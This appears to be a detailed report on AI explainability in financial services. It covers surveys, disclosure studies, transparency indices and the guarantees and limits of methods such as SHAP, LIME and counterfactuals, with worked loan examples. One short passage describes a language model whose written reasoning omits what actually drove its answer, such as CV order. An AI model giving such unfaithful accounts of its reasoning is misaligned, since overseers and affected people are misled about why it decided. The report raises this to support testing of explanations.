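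Regulators were more likely than firms to name model opacity and lack of explainability among the main risks. 56% of regulators did so, compared with 43% of vendors and 37% of financial firms. The 19-point gap between regulators and firms was the largest for any risk the Cambridge team compared. The team suggests that regulators need explanations to check whether a firm is complying with the rules, while firms may care less about tracing a model's logic if its outputs are accurate. Firms that didn't name opacity may still consider it a risk, because the question was about top risks and more firms named data privacy (74%) and unreliable outputs (70%). Among regulators, 33% called explainability and interpretability critical to their objectives, while 46% called them important but not the only factor.

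In an essay accompanying the Cambridge report, Eric Duflos of CGAP, an organisation that works on financial inclusion, writes that only 23% of industry actors are actively addressing the lack of explainability. This figure is hard to reconcile with the 50% who use explanation methods. In the question about methods, 23% is the share who were unsure or to whom the question did not apply.

FT Longitude, the Financial Times group's research business, surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026. It found that 63% would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance*. Only 18% said their banks had fully operational, embedded processes for governing AI models.

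The 63% is weaker evidence than the headline suggests, because an executive who "would consider" something has not agreed to do it. The answer may also depend heavily on the use. Giving up some transparency to catch more card fraud could benefit customers, if the bank quickly unblocks the cards it has stopped by mistake. The same trade-off is much worse in lending, where an applicant needs to know why the bank refused her. The question's wording also implies that better performance means less transparency, which isn't true of every model. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software to banks, sponsored the research.

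Still, the result fits the Cambridge finding that firms worry less about opacity than regulators do. It also has some practical importance because some banks are starting to let AI make decisions on its own. Of the executives surveyed, 10% said their banks already do this in credit or risk, and 76% expected it at scale within five years. If they are right, fewer loan officers will review each case, and banks will depend more on whatever explanations they can get from the model.

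### Supervisors who look for themselves

All of these surveys rely on what firms choose to report about themselves. Supervisors can go further, because they have the power to ask a firm for its documents and question its staff. Earlier in 2026, the FCA said it was asking firms how they explain AI-driven decisions, among other things, and promised to share examples of good and poor practice. It published *AI in financial services* (FCA, 2026) on 19 October, with examples from its supervisory work, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can try out AI systems with the regulator's support. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reproduces a media alert that summed up the problems as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Unlike the survey percentages, examples like these can show what a firm did with a particular system, but they don't show how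 common the practice is.

The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, is developing Project Noor through its Innovation Hub with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA. Bénédicte Nolens and Jack Lee of the Innovation Hub describe the project in the report from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. It aims to build a prototype that lets supervisors apply explanation methods to the models banks use and check for themselves whether a model is transparent, fair and robust. Banks would remain responsible for explaining their models, and Noor would not set a standard for how they do so.

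In workshops for the project, some regulators and firms reported some maturity in using explanation methods, but said that practice was not standardised and that supervisors had no common language for assessing it. For example, two banks could both report using SHAP even if one runs it every month on every loan model and the other ran it once, before launch. A supervisor with Noor's tools could examine both banks' models in the same way instead of relying on self-reporting, but would still need to know whether the explanation method gives the right reasons.

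## What organisations publish about explainability

A survey answer relies on one person's account of an organisation, whereas anyone can read a company's annual report. One research project has reviewed the public documents of thousands of companies, and another has examined those of the leading AI developers in more detail. Neither counted explanations of AI outputs, so the share of organisations that publish anything about explainability remains unknown. Their counts do show that companies can disclose information about their AI without explaining its outputs.

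### What 2,972 companies disclose

The largest study of this kind, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The researchers sampled more companies from sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers, and within each sector favoured companies with high market value and many employees.

The researchers used a large language model to fill in a questionnaire for each company from its annual reports, web pages on responsible AI, privacy policies and similar documents. They told it to record a practice only where a document stated it explicitly. They coded answers that required interpretation as "insufficient information". Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample. Companies could correct or add to their answers, but the researchers thank only 14 for actively sharing their practices, so nearly all of the data must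 come from public documents.

These are the results closest to explainability, as shares of all 2,972 companies:

| What the company publicly reports | Share | Companies (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% | 1,299 |
| At least one kind of AI impact assessment | 28% | 836 |
| Being able to trace ethical impacts to someone responsible | 15.4% | 458 |
| Adherence to an AI governance framework | 13% | 386 |
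| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% | 369 |
| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% | 80 |
| A way for employees to complain about AI | 2.3% | 68 |

Three figures have been given for the share of companies that commit to a governance framework, meaning published rules or principles such as the EU AI Act. A launch notice, the UN Innovation Network's *Responsible AI in practice*, gives one in ten, which is probably a loose rounding of 13%. One page of the full report gives 28.7%, then says that nearly nine in ten companies have made no such commitment. The 28.7% can't be right, because the share was below 15% in most sectors and only 34.4% in the highest, communication services. The report later gives 28.7% as the share of companies with impact assessments that also report a human-oversight policy, so someone may have copied the number into the wrong place.

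Even the 13% is weak evidence of action. Of the companies that named a framework, 53% named the EU AI Act, which is a law, so promising to follow it may not mean doing anything beyond what is already required. Another 43.6% named something outside the researchers' list of standard frameworks, and many of these were internal approaches that outsiders can't easily compare.

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO publish no figure on explainability, including how many companies tell people how an AI system reached a decision about them. They write that users should receive "meaningful transparency and explainability" and a way to challenge outcomes, but the figure they give alongside this is the 16% of companies that let users have their data deleted and stop AI systems from processing it. An applicant who was refused a loan could use that right and still not know why the bank refused her.

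The study's recommended questions for investors to ask companies don't cover explanations either. An investor comparing two banks could learn from the study which one has a board committee overseeing AI, but not which one can tell a rejected applicant the reason. The other results are poor substitutes for this information. Even if a bank can trace an ethical problem to a responsible manager, the applicant may still not know what counted against her.

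### What AI developers disclose about their models

Many companies build on other developers' AI models, so what they can explain depends partly on what those developers tell them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, giving one point for each adequate disclosure. Of the indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people are using it.

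The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

The two averages aren't directly comparable because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the team made some of the rest stricter. In 2024, for example, a developer could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the ones it had specifically trained the model for.

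The group of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025 and scored 26, 32, 14 and 14. The other nine developers averaged about 49, so including the newcomers lowered the overall average by more than 8 points.

Participation also fell, from 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreeing to submit a report on their own practices to only 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Much of the earlier improvement in scores, from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, came from new information that companies published in these reports, so the index partly measures whether companies are willing to answer the researchers' questions.

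Some of the decline did come from companies disclosing less, though. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

None of the 100 indicators covers whether anyone can explain a particular output. The closest is about "intermediate tokens", the text that some models write while working towards an answer. A developer gets a point for letting users see this text, whether or not it reflects how the model reached the answer. A developer gets another point for publishing the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives its model. Users could learn from these instructions why a chatbot refuses to discuss a topic, but not why it got a sum wrong.

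A perfect score would therefore not make a model explainable, but companies that deploy a low-scoring model can still run into trouble. Suppose a bank builds a chatbot on a developer's model, and the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she can't repay her mortgage early. The bank can check its own instructions and the documents it gave the chatbot. If those are correct, it needs to know whether the model learned an outdated rule from its training data. IBM was the only developer that described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it.

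Six developers, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Wan and colleagues found that the documentation for deployers may list what kinds of input and output a model handles but leave the rest undisclosed. Developers averaged 75% on measures that help deployers use a model safely, such as guidance on responsible use and protections against attack, compared with 38% on information about the model.

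Twelve of the 13 developers published evaluations of what their models can do, but none adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. A bank therefore can't tell from a high score on a financial reasoning test whether the model reasons well or was trained on the answers.

Each of the 13 developers publishes a log of changes to its models, but six disclose no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. A bank might spend a month working out how a model responds to questions about mortgages, only for the developer to replace it with one that responds differently. The scores are for the flagship models of May 2025, which developers have since replaced.

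Developers face some pressure to document more. The Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, has a voluntary reporting framework of 39 questions. According to Brookings, the framework covers whether developers publish clear documentation of their systems' capabilities and limitations for downstream users. The bank could learn from such documentation that a model is unreliable on recent changes in the law, but not whether that caused a particular mistake.

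Access to a model may matter more than its developer's transparency score for anyone who wants to study the model's outputs. Alibaba scored only 26, but it releases its model's weights (the parameters set during training), so a deployer can run the model on its own computers and use explanation methods that require access to its internal calculations. Writer had the second-highest score but doesn't release its model's weights, so its customers can't use such methods.

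### Government registers

Some governments publish registers of the AI systems that public bodies use. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a common template for describing their algorithmic tools. The template has fields for how a tool fits into a decision, what information it gives officials, how people review its output and how someone affected by the decision can appeal. US federal agencies publish inventories of their uses of AI.

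The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A process explanation demonstrates that the people who designed and used an AI system followed good practice, while an outcome explanation makes clear the reasoning behind a particular decision. A register entry can explain the process, at least in part, but it can't explain an outcome because it covers every decision made with the tool.

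A government department might use a model to choose which benefit claims its officials should check for fraud. If the department fills in every field of the record, a claimant under investigation could learn that the model exists, what kinds of data it uses, that an official makes the final decision and where she can appeal. Without the record, she might never have found out that a model was involved. She still wouldn't know why the model selected her claim. But if the record lists changes of address among the data and she has just moved house, she could ask the department whether the move was a factor.

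The number of entries in a register is a poor measure of openness unless readers know how many systems are in use. A department with five published records might have five tools or fifty. Even a complete set of records could contain very little information, for example if officials answer the question about human review with "staff check all outputs" and don't say how long staff spend on each one.

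### Disclosure and practice

People often assume that if a company does not report doing something, it does not do it. In the study of 2,972 companies, 72% did not report any AI impact assessment. Fowler (2026) writes in *The human cost of the AI governance gap* that these companies "do not conduct" one. Fowler is the Thomson Reuters Foundation's director of responsible business, so even people close to the data can make this mistake.

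Companies may do work on explainability that they don't publish, as they probably do with data protection. EU and UK law require companies to assess the risks before they process personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk, but companies don't generally have to publish the assessment. In the study, 18% of companies reported doing data protection impact assessments for AI. Many of the others probably do them but keep them internal, as a bank might with its documentation on how its credit model works.

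Fowler also changes the base of the 18% from the full sample to the companies that conduct some kind of assessment. That would be about 150 companies instead of about 535.

Researchers can also miss information that companies have published. For six developers that did not submit reports, Wan and colleagues compared their own search of public documents with one by an AI agent. On average, the agent missed information the human team had found on 8 of the 100 indicators and found information the team had missed on 13. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so people had to check everything. The study of 2,972 companies used a different system and questionnaire, so these numbers don't apply to it directly, but it probably also missed some information and included some irrelevant material.

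Such errors matter most for rare practices. If the language model wrongly recorded a published model register for 1% of the companies without one, about 29 of the 80 reported registers would be mistakes.

When Wan and colleagues sent developers their initial scores, the companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 19 indicators. Mostly because of these responses, final scores averaged almost 10 points higher than initial ones. Few of the 2,972 companies seem to have had a similar exchange with researchers, so the figures for those companies may also be too low.

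Companies may also publish policies that their staff don't follow. About 16 times as many companies publicly report an AI strategy as report a formal register of their AI models. Some of this gap must come from companies that keep a register but see no reason to mention it. But the business surveys also found that policies were more common than work on actual systems, and a company without a list of its models would struggle to explain all of its AI, even if it promised to in its strategy.

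More specific disclosures are more useful, but they have the same limits. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO describe how SAP, a German software company, puts every new internal AI feature through a formal onboarding process, which includes materials on how the system works and how it affects users' work. This is a more concrete explainability measure than a general commitment to transparency. But the account relies on what SAP supplied or published, without independent verification. It also doesn't show whether employees read the materials, or whether those who do are any better at noticing when the system is wrong.

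## How the main explanation methods work and what they guarantee

Firms in the 2024 British survey used feature importance and SHAP more than any other explanation methods. Each explanation method is designed to help people answer a narrow question about a model, but they often use the result to answer a different one, such as what a refused applicant should change. Whether they can safely do so depends on what the method calculates.

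### Permutation feature importance

Permutation feature importance ranks a model's inputs by how much the model's accuracy depends on each of them. A data scientist at a bank runs the credit model on past loans whose outcomes she knows and measures its error. She then shuffles the income column, so that every borrower keeps their own credit history but gets someone else's income, and runs the model again. The importance of income is the increase in error. She repeats this for each of the other columns.

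Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the model's error after scrambling an input by its original error, instead of subtracting one from the other. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling the input doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means that it makes no difference. They also point out that equally accurate models can depend on different inputs. One credit model might get most of its accuracy from income and another from savings, so a ranking of inputs describes one bank's model and is poor evidence about what makes people repay loans.

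Shuffling can give misleading results when inputs are correlated. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy, where shuffling forces the model to make predictions for pregnant men. In the bank's data, shuffling might pair an income of £18,000 with a mortgage of £900,000. The training data contains no such borrower, so the model's output is close to arbitrary, but the resulting error counts as much as any other.

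Hooker and Mentch simulated data with ten inputs, two of them strongly correlated. Random forests and neural networks ranked this pair above three other inputs that had the same true effect, and often above one with a larger effect. Linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add the results, ranked the inputs correctly.

One recommended alternative is to retrain the model without the input and measure how much accuracy it loses. This avoids creating impossible borrowers, but it no longer measures how much the original model relies on the input. If the data contain both annual income and monthly salary, the bank can drop either one with almost no loss of accuracy, so both will look unimportant.

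### SHAP

SHAP explains a single output, such as one applicant's score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. SHAP applies this rule to the model's inputs, dividing among them the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

Suppose the bank's model uses only income and credit history to give each applicant a risk score from 0 to 100, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 58. The homeowner's expected score is 50 when neither input is known, 60 when only her income is known, and 55 when only her credit history is known. With both known, her score is 75, so the bank refuses her.

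Together the two inputs add 25 points. On their own they would add 10 and 5, which leaves 10 points that appear only when the model has both. Shapley's rule is to reveal the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and average the points that each one adds:

| Order | Income adds | Credit history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then history | 10 (from 50 to 60) | 15 (from 60 to 75) |
| History first, then income | 20 (from 55 to 75) | 5 (from 50 to 55) |
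| Average | 15 | 10 |

The general formula for an input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term *v(S)* is the expected score when only the inputs in *S* are known, so the second bracket is what *i* adds to them. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, it is always one half:

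φ(income) = ½ (60 − 50) + ½ (75 − 55) = 15

φ(history) = ½ (55 − 50) + ½ (75 − 60) = 10

The number of sets doubles with every extra input, so a model with 20 inputs has more than a million. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that calculating exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, meaning nobody knows a fast method that works for every model. SHAP software therefore usually estimates them from a sample of sets, although some types of model allow shortcuts.

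Lundberg and Lee justify the method with three properties. Local accuracy means that the inputs' numbers and the average add up to the score, as 15, 10 and 50 add up to 75. Missingness means that an input absent from the case gets zero. Consistency means that if the bank changes its model so that income adds at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are known, income's number doesn't fall. Lundberg and Lee show that among methods that explain a score by adding up one number per input, only Shapley values have all three properties.

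These properties guarantee a principled division of the 25 points, but the applicant wants to know what to change. If she subtracts income's 15 points from 75, she gets 60, which is still above the cut-off, so she may conclude that the bank would have rejected her even without counting her income. But if the model had her credit history and not her income, her score would be 20 points lower, at 55, and the bank would have approved her. Income's share is only 15 points because it averages those 20 points with the 10 that income would add if the model had no information about her history.

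She can't use even the 20-point figure for her income to decide what to change, because it compares her income with an unknown income rather than a higher one. An extra £5,000 a year might lower her score by 20 points or not at all, and she can't tell which from the calculation.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, show how misleading this can be with a model that predicts heart disease. When they increased only one patient's age, the predicted risk went down. But when they plotted the SHAP values for age of this patient and the 50 most similar patients, the values rose with age, so a doctor would naturally conclude that the model would give the patient a higher risk if he were older. Changing the age can also alter the SHAP values of all the other inputs, which the plot for age doesn't show.

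### The choices inside a SHAP value

The bank's model can't score an incomplete application. To get a score "with only credit history known", someone has to fill in the missing income, and there is more than one way to do it.

When a borrower's income is treated as missing, the observational method averages the model's scores over incomes typical of people with her credit history. The interventional method averages over the incomes of all borrowers. If people with poor credit histories mostly have low incomes, the two averages can differ widely. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP observationally, but then simplify the calculation by treating the inputs as independent, which makes it interventional. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that analysts who want the observational version usually don't know how the missing inputs vary with the known ones,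 so they have to approximate this relationship.

The observational version can give points to inputs the model doesn't use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a model to predict deaths from four inputs, including waist size but not body mass index. Body mass index still got points because it is correlated with inputs the model did use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same with a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten inputs. An auditor who relied on these points could wrongly accuse a bank of using sex in its credit model.

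The interventional version always gives zero to an input that never affects the output. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) confirms that the observational version can give such an input a nonzero value. Like shuffling, however, the interventional version uses some scores for borrowers who could hardly exist.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between versions of SHAP depends on the purpose. A scientist looking for genes that affect a cancer drug wants to learn about the world more than about one model, and may want correlated genes to share the credit. For explaining decisions to refused loan applicants, they recommend the interventional version. They trained a model on data from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value under each version, and then set the top-ranked inputs to their averages one after another. Predicted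 risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. However, their model was linear on the scale they measured, and in a linear model an interventional SHAP value is exactly how much the output changes when someone sets that input to its average. The result was therefore almost guaranteed, and it isn't evidence that the ranking would help applicants when a model is more complicated.

The analyst also has to choose a baseline, the group or case with which to compare the applicant. The example uses the average score of all past borrowers, which is 50 points. If the bank instead compares her with approved borrowers, who average 30, there are 45 points to divide instead of 25, and credit history may get a larger share than income. If she asks why the bank refused her and approved her sister, her sister is the natural baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that such choices make the uniqueness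 of Shapley values meaningless in practice. Once the analyst has defined *v(S)*, the formula gives only one answer, but two banks could define it differently and send an applicant different reasons for the same score from the same model.

When inputs are correlated, the reasons an explanation method gives can also depend on chance in training. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider a credit model that uses annual income and the ratio of debt to income. If a bank trains it 20 times on the same data with different random starting points, SHAP could rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. They prove that when inputs are interchangeable, no ranking can simultaneously reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 trained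 models and reporting ties.

The differences between the SHAP explanations reflect real differences in how the 20 models work. The applicant's letter can be right about the model that refused her, even though an equally accurate model trained a day later would have produced a different letter. In practice, income and the debt ratio are not perfectly interchangeable, so the ranking may be more consistent than chance.

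### LIME

LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one that works only near a particular case. The method, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many altered copies of the case, runs the original model on each and gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the case. It then fits a short linear formula to the results, using only a handful of inputs. For applications like the homeowner's, the formula might add about 4 points of risk for each missed payment.

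Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated LIME on a model that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The model was right on 94% of posts it had not trained on. LIME showed that, for one post, the model relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. A developer who saw this would know that the model was likely to fail on posts from other sources.

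LIME's formula has no guarantee like SHAP's local accuracy. If the original model changes sharply around the case, there may be no straight-line formula that fits it. The analyst can measure how well the formula matches the model on the altered copies and report the result. The analyst also has to decide how to alter the case and how quickly the weights should fall with distance. Lundberg and Lee found that one particular set of weights makes LIME's answer equal to the Shapley values.

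### Saliency maps

An image classifier's inputs are pixels, and a list of 50,000 numbers, one for each pixel, is too long to interpret. A saliency map displays the numbers as an image of the same size as the input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a version that highlights the areas that distinguish a given class, such as "dog". The basic calculation uses the gradient, which is how fast the class score would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. The pixels with the steepest gradients appear brightest.

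A map like this can reveal that a model for chest X-rays responds to a hospital's watermark in the corner. It is less useful when the bright area is where a doctor would look anyway, because it shows only the location, not what the model detected there. A gradient also measures only the effect of tiny changes to the image. If the model is already almost certain, slightly changing the lung pixels may not affect the score, even though blanking them out would.

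Integrated gradients, a related method, deals with larger changes. It starts from a baseline image, often completely black, moves in small steps towards the real image and adds up each pixel's gradients along the way. It then multiplies each pixel's total by the difference between its values in the real image and the baseline. As with SHAP, the results add up to the difference between the model's scores for the two images. But with a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the real image always gets zero, even when the model's score depends on a dark patch.

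### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions. Given an application *x* to a bank, a program looks for the smallest change *v* for which the model's decision on *x + v* differs from its decision on *x*. Someone has to define "smallest", for example by deciding whether £1,000 more in savings is a bigger change than one fewer credit card. The bank may also want to rule out changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

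A correct counterfactual guarantees that the model would approve the application with exactly the stated changes. This is closer to what the applicant wants than a SHAP value, but she will probably assume it guarantees more. In an example from Günther and colleagues' paper on explanation cards, a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account learns that she would need $14,000 in the account. She plans to save for two years, assuming that more than $14,000 would also be enough and that being 34 by then won't matter.

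Neither assumption has to be true. One example is a random forest whose decision boundary is shaped so that going further in the recommended direction turns the approval back into a refusal. A bank may be unlikely to use such a model, but the applicant can't tell from the letter whether it did.

Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach a card stating which conclusions are safe. They made one for a decision tree trained on German credit data from the time of the Deutschmark. According to the card, an applicant should open a savings account and put in 100 marks, and any larger amount will also work as long as she doesn't open a checking account. The card also states that a change of job or in the number of her dependants could alter the decision. The bank can work this out because it has the model, although this is much easier for a decision tree than for a large neural network.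 The advice may no longer hold if the bank replaces the model before she reapplies.

### Interpretable models

Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Suppose a bank calculates an applicant's risk score by starting at 90, subtracting 1 for every £1,000 of annual income and adding 8 for every missed payment. An applicant with £50,000 and three missed payments scores 90 − 50 + 24 = 64, which is above the cut-off of 58, so the bank rejects her. She can work out that it would have approved her with £6,000 more income or one fewer missed payment.

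A model can be more flexible than this and still be readable. In an additive model, each input has its own curve, and the score is the sum of the curves' heights. The curve for income might fall steeply up to £40,000 and then flatten out. It shows how a raise would change the score if nothing else changed. Interventional SHAP values also behave as people expect in these models, because each one is the height of the input's curve minus that curve's average height.

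Additive models can't represent interactions between variables unless the designer adds them. For example, if a missed payment should count more against people with short credit histories, the model needs a separate term for that combination. The model becomes unreadable if it has too many of these terms.

An interpretable model shows the real reason for a score, but the reason can be a bad one. A readable formula may lower an applicant's score for something unrelated to repaying a loan, but a regulator can find where the formula does so.

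### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive SHAP value for an input doesn't guarantee that increasing the input would increase the output. For flexible models, they proved that a reader who uses SHAP values to predict whether the output would increase can't count on doing better than guessing. Many uses of SHAP depend on this prediction.

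Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline average. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate term for each input, each input's number depends only on its own term. In such a model, a method with both properties must give each input the value of its term for this applicant minus that term's average over the baseline. This number shows how far the term is above or below its average, but not whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output.

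Suppose two models use only income, and the baseline consists of two earlier borrowers, one on £30,000 and one on £90,000:

| Income | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 (baseline) | 80 | 80 |
| £50,000 (the applicant) | 75 | 75 |
| £60,000 | 65 | 80 |
| £90,000 (baseline) | 40 | 40 |

The baseline average is 60 in both models, so income gets 75 − 60 = 15 points in both. But a £10,000 raise would lower the applicant's risk by 10 points in model A and increase it by 5 in model B. Someone who sees only the 15 points can't tell whether a raise would lower or increase her risk.

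The theorem has two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around the case, and some of the baseline lies outside the range the reader asks about. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to behave near the case in any of the ways the reader wants to tell apart, and to take whatever shape is needed elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not.

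A rule for reading an attribution might be "if income has a positive number, a raise would help". Any such rule has a lowest probability of being right across all models where a raise would help, and another across all models where a raise would hurt. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, a total that tossing a coin already reaches with 50% for each.

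This result covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about any particular bank's model. Training tends to produce some models and not others, and it may rarely produce one as strange as model B. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves this possibility open, but SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in most of their own tests on trained networks. They also considered a family of curves too simple for the theorem to apply. For a typical spread of these curves, the sign of the attribution was wrong between 25% and 50% of the time.

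A Shapley value at or near zero is no safer to interpret than a positive one. Bilodeau and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues on clinical trials, which took values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, an inference that is invalid in general. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs further models in which an input that matters to the prediction gets a SHAP value of exactly zero.

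Complete and linear methods do recover the behaviour of a linear model. For a small enough change, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to an input. Best of all, anyone with access to the model can test a specific change directly. If an applicant wants to know how a salary of £60,000 would affect the result, the bank can enter that figure and run the model. More general questions take more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to find out whether small changes to any of ten inputs noticeably affect the output, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. A bank can easily do that with a credit model, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

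Günther, Szabados and colleagues extended the theory to more methods in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026). They start with all the models that fit what the reader already knows, including the output for the case being explained, and then keep only those that also fit the explanation. The explanation is informative if narrowing the set rules out some of the ways the model could behave on other cases. Otherwise, the reader has learned nothing certain about how the model treats anyone else.

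By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, where depth is the number of tests a tree applies before reaching an answer. A deep enough tree can separate each case from the others, so it can match any SHAP values while giving other applicants any outcome. SHAP becomes informative once the reader knows a limit on the depth. Gradients are informative if they can't change too quickly from one case to the next.

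A counterfactual is informative even for a very flexible model if it is the closest possible one, because the model must then refuse every application nearer to the original. Practical search programs aren't guaranteed to find the closest one. They return some nearby application that the model would approve, which may reveal nothing about the applications around it.

Günther and colleagues proved that explanations that are uninformative individually remain uninformative when any finite number of them are combined. However, their definition of "informative" covers only what a reader can rule out with certainty. Someone who sees a thousand SHAP values might still learn what is probable, which they leave for future research. Their positive results are modest too, since an explanation counts as informative even if it establishes the model's behaviour only in a tiny region around the applicant.

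The negative result matters in practice even though every real decision tree has a limited depth, because the applicant doesn't know the limit. Without it, the SHAP values could have come from almost any model. A bank that wants its explanations to support conclusions therefore also has to disclose something about the model, such as its depth or how stable the explanation is.

### Why language models are harder

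A ranking of thousands of words is little use to a lawyer checking a language model's summary of a contract, and it is also very hard to calculate. With 12,000 words, the number of sets in the Shapley formula has more than 3,600 digits. Analysts can estimate the scores from a sample of these sets or group the words into paragraphs, but the grouping is another choice that affects the result. Images raise the same difficulty, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that what should count as an input in an image is ambiguous.

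It is also unclear what a missing word means. An analyst can replace an unknown income with the average, but there is no average word, and deleting "not" from a clause reverses its meaning. SHAP also needs a numerical output, and a summary is text, so the analyst has to pick a number, such as the probability that the model assigns to one sentence, and the result explains only that number. Günther and colleagues restrict their theorems on informative explanations to tabular data and leave text and language models for later work.

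Another way to explain a language model's answer is to cite sources. The system searches a collection of documents, gives the model the relevant passages along with the question, and links statements in the answer to those passages. A lawyer reading a contract summary can then open clause 14 and check whether it supports the summary. That check is often what she needs most, but it doesn't show that the model used clause 14. The model might have written the sentence from patterns in its training data and attached a plausible reference. To test this, an analyst can remove the passage and see whether the answer changes.

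Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer because each new word depends on the text before it. A reader may also spot a wrong step in the reasoning. But the text isn't guaranteed to mention everything that affected the answer. A model that compares two job applicants might write only about their experience and still favour whichever CV came first. The employer could detect this by swapping the order of the CVs.

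Researchers also study a model's internal activity, the numbers that pass between its layers while it processes a text. They look for patterns that correspond to a concept, such as a legal deadline, then strengthen or suppress one and see how the output changes. A successful intervention provides evidence of cause and effect that citations and written reasoning cannot. But the method requires access to the model's weights, usually covers only a small part of what the model does, and produces results that take expertise to interpret.

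## Tests of whether explanations match what the model does

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed. If a bank's model refuses people because of where they live, an explanation that attributes the refusals to missed payments is unfaithful, even if loan officers find it convincing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise separates what a model does from what a person would do with the same information. Researchers can test faithfulness without asking users, by changing the input or the model and checking whether the results fit the explanation.

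### Removing inputs

If an explanation gives income as the main reason for a refusal, removing income should change the model's score a lot. Researchers call the size of this change comprehensiveness. They can also test sufficiency by keeping only the inputs that the explanation lists. The explanation does well on this test if the score barely changes.

These two tests can disagree. Suppose a bank's model uses annual income, monthly salary and credit history, and the average score is 50. The homeowner's low annual income adds 20 points of risk. Her monthly salary would add the same 20 points, but the model adds them only once, however many of the two figures it has. Her credit history adds 10, so her full score is 80. One explanation names annual income as the main reason for the refusal, and another names credit history:

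| Input named | Score without it | Score with only that input |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income | 80 | 70 |
| Credit history | 70 | 60 |

The explanation that names credit history does better on comprehensiveness, because removing credit history lowers the score by 10 points, while removing annual income changes nothing. The explanation that names annual income does better on sufficiency, because annual income alone gives a score within 10 points of the full score. An auditor who runs only one test could therefore prefer either explanation, depending on the test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats such reversals as a practical problem for developers and auditors.

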